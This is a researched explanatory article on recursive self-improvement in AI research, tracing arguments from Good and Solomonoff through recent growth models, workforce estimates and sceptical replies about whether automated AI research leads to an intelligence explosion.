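# Recursive self-improvement in AI research, competition between research groups, and the path to superhuman intelligence

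## What the question is and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since at least 1959. For most of that time it was a thought experiment, because no program could do useful AI research. Now frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, give much of their programming and a growing part of their experimental work to AI agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps.

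Two claims about this process often travel together. The first is that AI doing AI research could lead to human-level AI, which can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, and then to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual domains. The second is that many competing research groups bring these systems sooner than one group or a few would. The first claim concerns a feedback inside the research. The second concerns how many organisations do the research and how they affect one another. Either can hold without the other:

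| | Many groups bring it sooner | Many groups make no difference, or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research by AI leads to superintelligence** | Automated research feeds on itself, and rivals add ideas, money and urgency | Automated research feeds on itself inside one leading group, and rivals mostly split the available chips and talent |
| **AI research by AI does not lead there** | The feedback fades, but rivalry still speeds up research that people lead | The feedback fades, and the number of groups changes little |

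Superintelligence is still possible in the bottom row, since people might reach it by slower means. The columns are ambiguous because they could describe either of two comparisons. Ten groups with ten times the chips of one group will probably get further than it does, but they might not get further than a single group with the same total of chips and people. Evidence for one comparison does not settle the other.

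### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The first claim goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) he wrote that once people had a good enough machine they could set it to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He gave the argument its lasting form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

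1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps hold up fairly well. People designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work. If its successor is a better designer still, the successor can do the same. But an endless run of improvements is an explosion only if each improvement comes at least as fast as the last and is at least as large, and Good gives no reason to expect that.

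Suppose each generation of AI is 10 percent better than the one before, and the first takes a year to design. If each later generation takes twice as long as its predecessor, five generations take 31 years and the total gain is about 61 percent. If each takes half as long, an infinite series of generations takes no more than two years. Both cases satisfy Good's premises. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether the designers improve faster than the next design gets harder, and a definition of intelligence can't settle that.

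Good also had to explain how to get from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if anyone could build such a machine, it seemed "fairly probable" that twice the money would produce an ultraintelligent one. In the meantime, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership, which is roughly how AI companies work today.

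### Solomonoff's timetable

Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, wrote the missing step down as an equation. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, laid out a series of milestones, the last three of which were a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in its chosen fields, a machine equal to the entire community of computer scientists, and a machine with many times that community's capacity. To get from the second of these to the third he used two equations:

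dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. The quantity x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The first equation states that money buys researchers at the going price of computing. The second states that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years, the pace he saw around him. Together the equations give

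dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and the squared term makes the community's growth rate rise with its size. For any positive spending, c reaches infinity on a finite date. If a year's spending at starting prices would buy the equal of the whole human community (R = 1), that date is about four and a half years off. At a tenth of that spending it is about eleven years off, and at a hundredth about twenty-one and a half.

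He then estimated dates. He guessed that hardware to match one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of repeated halving would reduce that to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year after that would put the infinite point around 2036. These estimates assumed a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could be 1 to 50 years away, so his latest dates for the final milestone extend to about 2070.

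Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead estimated a growth factor of at least 100 over the eleven years. He was least confident that the price of computing would keep falling steadily, which had so far required one radically new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

His second equation contains the premise missing from Good's argument, that each researcher adds the same percentage improvement however far the technology has already come. If later improvements take more work than earlier ones, the infinite point comes later or never. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, credit Solomonoff with the first discussion of this kind of growth in AI. They add that in finite systems friction usually bends such a curve into an S shape well before growth could become infinite,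 and that nobody knows where the curve would bend for automated AI research.

### How a frontier model is made

Both men imagined a machine that designs machines. To do that today, AI would have to take over a long series of different jobs, some of which are much easier to automate than others.

AI research begins with ideas, such as a change to the neural network's structure, a new source of data or a different training method. Full-sized training runs are far too expensive for testing these ideas, so researchers try each one on small models and check whether any improvement holds as the models get larger. Testing them means writing code, launching runs, finding bugs and reading results hundreds of times. AI agents can now do much of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying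 out a well-specified experiment.

The ideas that survive go into the main training run. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data that developers have collected, filtered and cleaned. Agents can help prepare the data, write the supporting software and watch the run for faults, but the computation takes weeks or months. Extra researchers, human or artificial, cannot speed up a run that has already started, though they can make the next one more efficient.

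In post-training, the next stage, developers teach the raw model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, partly by showing it good answers and partly by rewarding success on practice tasks. People used to supply most of the answers and grades, but AI models can now supply many of both. Developers then evaluate what the model can do and how it might cause harm. Agents can write and run the tests, but someone has to decide what result is good enough. After release, the developer keeps the model running, watches how people use it and applies what it learns to the next model.

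In real projects, the stages often overlap and repeat, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and a job such as writing experiment code appears in several of them. For that reason, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the work by kind of activity: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It breaks these into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

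OpenAI applied these six categories to its own agents and found growth in every kind of research activity between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic likewise finds that its largest remaining gap is in choosing goals. This unevenness matters because a slow step can hold up the rest. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, research would run only ten times as fast.

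### The software loop and the hardware loop

Better AI can speed up AI development in two ways. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data or code, and the developer uses them in its next experiment or model, on chips it already owns. One turn of this loop takes weeks or months. In the hardware loop, the one Solomonoff modelled, AI systems help design better chips, which someone must then manufacture, install and supply with electricity. One turn takes years, because finishing a design early does not speed up the construction of factories and power lines.

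Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computing for the same result. They multiply these to get roughly elevenfold growth a year, which they round down to ten. Of these three factors, automated researchers could quickly improve only algorithmic efficiency. If models become three times as efficient to run, the same chips can run three times as many artificial researchers, who can then work on further efficiency gains.

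An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, in which years of advances happen in months or less. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from the software loop alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Even that loop depends on hardware, because every experiment uses computing power that could have gone to something else.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

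The oldest idea of recursive self-improvement is a single program that rewrites itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the strictest version as the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has formally proved that the change is beneficial. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky required instead that self-improvement expand the system's capacity to improve, not only its performance at tasks.

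Current practice at the AI companies looks unlike either. A research organisation of people, code, chips and AI models builds a new model, which becomes a better tool for the same organisation. No program edits itself, and people still take part at several stages. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the endpoint of this process, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states that it has not reached that point. A broader sense, which counts any AI contribution to making better AI even if people still take part, suits the present question better because the feedback could become strong well before people are no longer involved, though it could also stay weak. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that some observers see the current use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming,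 while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

A second distinction is between bounded and open-ended self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines bounded self-refinement as improvement against a fixed, external measure, such as a set of programming tests. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the measure, or the mechanism that makes the improvements. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed study the bounded kind. Similarly, in the smaller survey in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69 percent of 45 systems work towards a target that a machine can check. By this definition, an AI company is already open-ended, since it keeps changing its tests and methods, but people make most of those changes.

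In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish the system under improvement from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. A fixed improver can produce better systems round after round without getting better at finding improvements. A model that gains ten points on a mathematics test has improved, but determining whether it is also more useful for building its successor requires separate evidence.

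### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Neither human-level AI nor superintelligence has an agreed test, partly because writers disagree about whom the machine has to match or beat. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind define human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. Nick Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar for superintelligence. Their system must reliably beat well-coordinated groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

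The choice of tasks also causes problems. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to make one definition of human-level AI measurable. The machine would have to match the median paid worker in 95 percent of the occupations that the US government lists, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. This definition is concrete, but the list includes roofers and dentists, so a system that outperformed every living scientist could fail because it couldn't do physical work. The cost limit is also debatable, since a machine 10,000 times as expensive as a person would replace hardly anyone.

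Real systems also have jagged abilities, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so whether a system counts as superhuman depends on how a test weights the tasks. The human standard also changes, because people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, they could match any superintelligence by first building one. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by allowing their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010, which makes the definition firmer but also means that nobody can ever run the test.

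## The case that automated AI research leads to an intelligence explosion

Good gave no reason to expect each improvement in AI to come at least as fast as the last, but later writers have tried to supply one. They now argue that once AI can do the work of expert AI researchers, a company will be able to run millions of artificial researchers on chips it already owns. These researchers would make AI software more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them, and they would find further gains. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the argument works only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

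### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats an intelligence explosion as a question of returns on investment. An AI can invest its cognitive work in improving AI, which yields more or better cognitive work to reinvest. Whether this keeps growing depends on the return from each round. The paper compares this to the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, the neutron level rose after each step and then levelled off, because k was still below 1. After the final pull, k was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down.

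If the equivalent of k for AI is below 1, self-improvement dies out. Many search problems require exponentially more computing for each equal gain, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might achieve only slightly more than one. If k is just above 1, AI adds to the world economy much as new workers and inventions have, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is well above 1 and each round is short, the first AI to sustain its returns improves enormously before anyone can build a new chip factory.

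Yudkowsky expected a k well above 1, partly because of human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, which is what one might expect if intelligence became steeply harder to improve. Evolution has no foresight, and *Homo erectus* could not use its intelligence to choose the next mutations. Farming, science and computers later made people far more productive, but nobody could use those gains to make human brains larger or faster. An AI that designs AI could use each gain in intelligence to make the next one.

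The fossil evidence is limited because it comes from a single lineage, and elapsed time only roughly measures how much selection took place. Engineers may also struggle with problems that natural selection solved easily. Yudkowsky called the simple version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a longer analysis led to much the same conclusion.

Yudkowsky also considered what would happen to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, if the researchers ran on computers. If human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, researchers running on the faster machines would need 9 months for the next doubling, then 4.5, and speeds would reach infinity after 36 months in total. He used these numbers, which he did not believe, to show that a trend set by people who think at a constant speed is a poor guide to what faster researchers would do.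 Anyone who expects the old trend to continue has to explain why chips would become harder to improve at exactly the rate that researchers speed up.

The 36-month figure and Solomonoff's infinite date both depend on the premise that every doubling takes the same amount of research. But as Yudkowsky himself pointed out, Intel has had to invest exponentially more researcher-hours and money in each new generation of chips. Computing power still doubled in less time than the investment did. If artificial researchers multiplied in step with computing power, their number would grow faster than the difficulty of the research, and progress would still accelerate, though less sharply than in the simple calculation. More recent versions of the argument rest on the same comparison, between how fast a technology improves and how fast the effort it requires grows.

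Good assumed that an intelligence explosion would start with a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky thought this was much more than necessary. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, is not enough, since running one over itself repeatedly does not keep making it better. His upper limit was an AI equivalent of von Neumann that could think faster and follow more lines of research at once than any earlier AI designer. If that machine could not build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His best guess was that the threshold lay somewhere between the two. An AI could therefore start an intelligence explosion by being very good at AI research, even if it were still poor at persuading people or running a company.

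### The workforce step

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from an AI that can do any remote worker's job at a leading AI company, and ask what would happen if the stock of chips then stopped growing. Chan, Winter and colleagues make a similar argument with newer evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Those colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They do not claim that an intelligence explosion is certain, but they conclude that it is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

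Both papers begin by calculating how many artificial researchers one company could run. Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a company's models can generate in a day by the number one artificial researcher needs for a day of research. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

1. OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day.
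2. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day.
3. Ten trillion divided by 500,000 is 20 million researchers.

The number of tokens needed for a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the full range is 2 million to 200 million. For comparison, frontier developers each employ thousands of researchers.

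The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million workers in October 2025, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's capacity equal to 80 million people. The second uses software tasks that people had also done, on which GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a day's worth of human work. That implies only 2.4 to 24 million people. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough figure for the human brain's gives about 100,000. Even that is ten times the number of people who work at all the frontier developers combined, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10,000.

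Eth and Davidson reach a similar conclusion from the computing power needed for training. Training a frontier model takes so much that the same chips could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The number of copies rises as models grow. Under the usual rule for dividing computing power between training a larger model and using more data, 100 times as much computing power for training produces a model that needs only 10 times as much to run, so the training chips can run 10 times as many copies.

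These estimates of how many researchers a company could run assume that AI reaches expert level without needing more computation than today's models, and that the company stops serving customers and uses all its capacity for running models on research. The assumption about computation is more doubtful, because the first expert-level AI may have to think for a very long time. Eth and Davidson give the example of a system that needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of that system would do the work of only a few thousand people.

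They expect this to be temporary, because they estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that rate, a system a thousand times too expensive would become affordable in about five years, or sooner if AI had already accelerated the research. Artificial researchers could also work around the clock, and one with a good plan could copy itself to carry it out. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American developer would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

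Twenty million researchers would not necessarily make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for the results of others. Phil Trammell argues, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that progress could stall because nobody can divide, coordinate and recombine the work of so many. Even so, Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, which makes it hard to believe that a huge increase in researchers would have almost no effect.

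### The growth equation

To find out whether the workforce would go on growing fast enough, most recent papers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Economic growth had stayed roughly steady over the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially, which suggested that each further improvement took more research than the last. In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the equation is:

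dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

- **A** is the level of AI technology. In the simplest case it is the efficiency of the software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- **R** is the amount of research under way at a given moment, whether people or AI systems do it. (Solomonoff used the same letter for spending.)
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for the general productivity of research. It changes how fast everything happens but not whether progress accelerates.
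- **λ** (lambda), the duplication parameter, is how much of an increase in parallel effort turns into faster progress. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed, and 10,000 times as many make research only 100 times faster.
- **β** (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a given research effort adds the same percentage to A however advanced the technology is, which was Solomonoff's assumption. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount, a smaller and smaller percentage as A grows.

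Dividing both sides by A gives its percentage growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If A doubles, A^(−β) shrinks by a factor of 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. To keep the growth rate constant, R^λ has to rise by the same factor, which means research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). In most industries the extra effort has to come from hiring more people, and if hiring stops, progress slows.

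Full automation removes the dependence on hiring. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling A therefore doubles R. Each doubling of the technology doubles the workforce, while steady progress requires it to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The workforce keeps up if β is no larger than λ. The ratio of the two is the returns to research effort:

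r = λ/β

If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the ideas get harder, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, it slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A after the substitution. That number crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.)

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before AI takes over the work. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. More researchers and faster progress are not enough to show that r is high. A field with an r of 0.5 can improve quickly for decades if people keep adding effort, but automating it would not make its progress self-accelerating.

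The equation is only an assumption about how research works. Eth and Davidson support it with evidence from other industries, such as transistors and solar panels, where exponential growth in cumulative production accompanied exponential declines in cost over several decades. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect and that a different relationship could overturn their analysis. Ord shows that growth faster than exponential does not always reach infinity on a finite date, although it does in most of these models. If dA/dt were proportional to A × log A, for example, progress would accelerate forever without reaching infinity.

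### How fast the doublings would come

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with a single artificial researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps requiring 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three-quarters as long, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. But if the second doubling requires six papers and the third requires eighteen, progress slows: two researchers need three months for the second, and four researchers need four and a half months for the third.

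In general, with no duplication of work (λ = 1), each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. It therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. For r = 1.2 this factor is about 0.89, and for r = 0.7 it is about 1.35. If AI research is fully automated, chips are fixed and the first doubling takes six months, the doublings then take the following number of months:

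| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 3rd | 4.8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| 10th | 2.1 | 6.0 | 87 |
| Total for ten doublings | 38 | 60 | 321 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. From the same starting pace, they take a little over three years when r is 1.2 and almost twenty-seven when it is 0.7. When r is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that the modelled efficiency becomes infinite after about 55 months.

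An r only slightly above 1 doesn't produce an explosion right away. At an r of 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start only after software efficiency has doubled about twenty times, a millionfold increase that takes around four years. If the software runs out of improvements before then, progress never becomes ten times as fast, even though r started above 1.

Chan and colleagues' model reaches that point much sooner. They average the estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months. This is partly because λ is above 1, which implies that researchers become more productive as more of them work in parallel. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. With the same r and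 starting pace but a λ of 1, a tenfold acceleration takes about two years.

These results also depend on the starting pace. In the table, progress begins at about today's speed, but the first fully automated researchers would probably outnumber the people they replaced many times over. Eth and Davidson therefore suppose that the first doubling might take only one month. Every duration in the table would then be one-sixth as long. With an r of 1.2, ten doublings would take a little over six months. Even with an r of 0.7, the first five would take about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient, after which progress would slow. So full automation could cause a year or so of very rapid progress without a self-sustaining explosion.

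For the doubling times to go on shrinking by the same factor, several other things must stay the same:

- r itself has to hold, which means that ideas cannot start getting harder to find at a faster rate than before. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs and signals take time to cross them, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.
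- λ has to stay the same as the workforce grows. A constant λ below 1 already weakens acceleration and slowdown alike. With an r of 1.2 and a λ of 0.5, for instance, each doubling takes about 94 percent as long as the last instead of 89 percent.
- Research must remain fully automated, with the same share of the chips running the researchers.
- No other input can become the constraint, including computing power for experiments, new data and the months needed for a large training run.

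Ord looks more closely at the last of these conditions. Generation time, as he uses the term, is the time from one AI system to an improved successor that does the next round of research. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately contributed to further research. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, growth can still be extremely fast, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements become. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. People in the field use such curves to describe the period before some limit takes effect.

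The simplest version of the model also leaves out gains in intelligence. If A measures only efficiency, increasing it produces more artificial researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would do so when that brought larger gains. Yudkowsky had similarly ranked more minds as the least valuable improvement, larger or faster minds as more valuable, and better-designed minds as the most valuable.

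But the limited value of adding more researchers can also count against an explosion. Tadepalli observes that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is implausible, running more copies of an AI system will not make up for the abilities it lacks. An explosion would need AI to become more capable as well as cheaper to run.

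### Why earlier feedback loops did not explode

One objection is that AI that helps with AI research is just another useful tool, since technologies have long fed back into their own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that this is arguably true of most technologies, and that AI has had feedback loops for years. Engineers use computers to design computer chips, and better chips allow better design software. This loop produced decades of exponential improvement, but that was well short of an explosion.

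Chan and colleagues answer that the difference may lie in how much of the work the technology can take over. Chip-design software does calculations that no person could do by hand, but engineers still decide what to build and solve the problems the software can't. Even infinitely fast tools can speed up the work only tenfold if people still do a tenth of it, or a hundredfold if they do a hundredth. The speed-up therefore levels off if people keep doing a fixed share of the work. In the growth equation, R stops rising in step with A, because the number of people does not double when the level of technology does.

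AI could be different because a better model can take over tasks its predecessor could not do, as well as doing the old ones faster. The work left to humans limits the speed-up, so the limit rises as their share shrinks and disappears if it reaches zero. The workforce could then grow as fast as the software improves. Chan and colleagues calculate that even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand a fully automated workforce a hundredfold in months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Software improvements also don't have to wait for factories, as chip design did.

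This explains why earlier loops levelled off, but it shows only that AI could be different. The claim that AI research will be fully automated needs separate evidence. The tasks that people still do at AI companies, such as choosing goals and judging which results to pursue, may be the hardest to hand over. The fact that partial automation has not yet caused an explosion is also weak evidence against a later one. At 80 or 90 percent automation, AI research would have a large but limited speed-up, as chip design did, whether or not an explosion was coming.

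Full automation may not be necessary either. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, but their share keeps shrinking as AI improves. An explosion can still happen if AI becomes efficient fast enough to supply a rapidly growing amount of labour, and takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people do not hold that labour back. If either process is too slow, it eventually limits overall progress. The argument therefore depends on these two rates, which researchers can try to measure now, rather than on when the last human task is automated.

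## The case that self-improvement stays gradual or fades

Many researchers accept that AI can help with AI research but doubt that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. They hold at least three views. Some think better tools never change the pace of research much. Others expect AI to speed research up for a while, until the remaining problems get too hard. Others think AI research may well accelerate, but that hospitals, factories and governments will be slow to adopt the results. These views need separate answers. For example, a drug regulator taking ten years to approve an AI-designed medicine is no reason to expect AI research itself to slow down.

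For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the frontier developers. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people they invited did not take part. Company staff see unreleased systems, but their money and careers depend on fast progress, so it's hard to know which group to trust more.

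### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that better AI would not change the pace of progress much. One of his reasons is that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. In his view, most of our problem-solving ability is in books, computers and institutions, and a smarter AI would be one more part of a civilisation that has long been improving itself.

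In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet also argues from the record of science. He says science already uses its own results to advance, since it produced the computers and the internet that scientists now use, yet it consumes exponentially growing resources for what he considers linear progress. He cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years and found that ratings stayed roughly flat across disciplines. Chollet thinks this happens because removing one bottleneck exposes another. He compares it to a vehicle whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates but still meets air resistance. He calls this an intuition and not a proof.

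Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He agreed that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but argued that it might need only a little. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself, without using any human games. This is a good counterexample to the idea that expertise takes a whole culture to build. But Go has exact rules, and a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer.

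AI research is only partly like that. An agent can find out in minutes whether its code runs faster, but nobody can check so quickly whether a research direction deserves two years of work. Salvaggio (2026) similarly argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers improved current models by rewarding answers a computer can verify, mostly in mathematics and code, and that those gains may not extend to choosing hypotheses or abandoning a failed approach. Chollet's point about surroundings therefore holds in a narrower form, as a reason to expect AI to take over some parts of research late. But his evidence is badly out of date. He wrote that AI systems were specialised in extremely narrow tasks, such as playing Go or sorting images, whereas a single model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions.

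Yudkowsky countered the claim about linear progress by pointing to world GDP, which has grown exponentially. That growth disproves Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, but steady exponential growth isn't an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, and blamed the bureaucracies of science.

Chollet describes scientific progress as exponential effort producing linear output. Suppose, for example, that every step of progress is equally important and takes twice as much research as the last. If society doubles the number of scientists every decade, it makes one step per decade. But suppose AI researchers did the work instead, and each step let the same chips run more of them. Progress would then speed up if each step more than doubled their number, and slow down if each step less than doubled it.

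The historical record fits both cases, because the number of scientists grew for other reasons, such as larger populations and budgets. We therefore can't infer from Chollet's evidence what happens once research output itself increases the research effort. He also suggested that society adjusts its spending on science to keep progress linear, because people expect linear progress. If so, funding decisions partly explain the flat curves.

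Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI is easier to test. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, since they would still have to wait for experiments. The first real evidence suggests a smaller speedup. Salvaggio reports that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. METR attributed about 80 percent of that acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Still, a pace anywhere near double is hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim, which implies that AI assistance should make little difference.

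### Diminishing returns and the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that a sustained period of accelerating growth would then leave AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He regards this claim as extraordinary and in need of correspondingly strong evidence, because rapid growth often stops. For example, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Birth rates fell instead, and UN projections from 2019 show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

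Thorstad finds the philosophical arguments for the hypothesis too weak to meet this standard. David Chalmers, for example, argued that small differences in ability produce large differences in what people can design, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right to the extent that anyone still relies on Turing, but the more recent case for an explosion relies on estimates of r, the returns to research effort.

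Thorstad's main objection to that case is that good ideas get harder to find. One of his examples is computer chips, where research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research to keep improving at the same rate. But at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the same period. That is more than 21 doublings of output for just over four doublings of research effort, which gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration.

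Medicine looks much worse, with the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research falling from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Ideas got harder to find in both fields, so that alone can't show whether AI research would accelerate or fade. Forethought judges that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, but it measures effort by the number of human researchers, which leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments.

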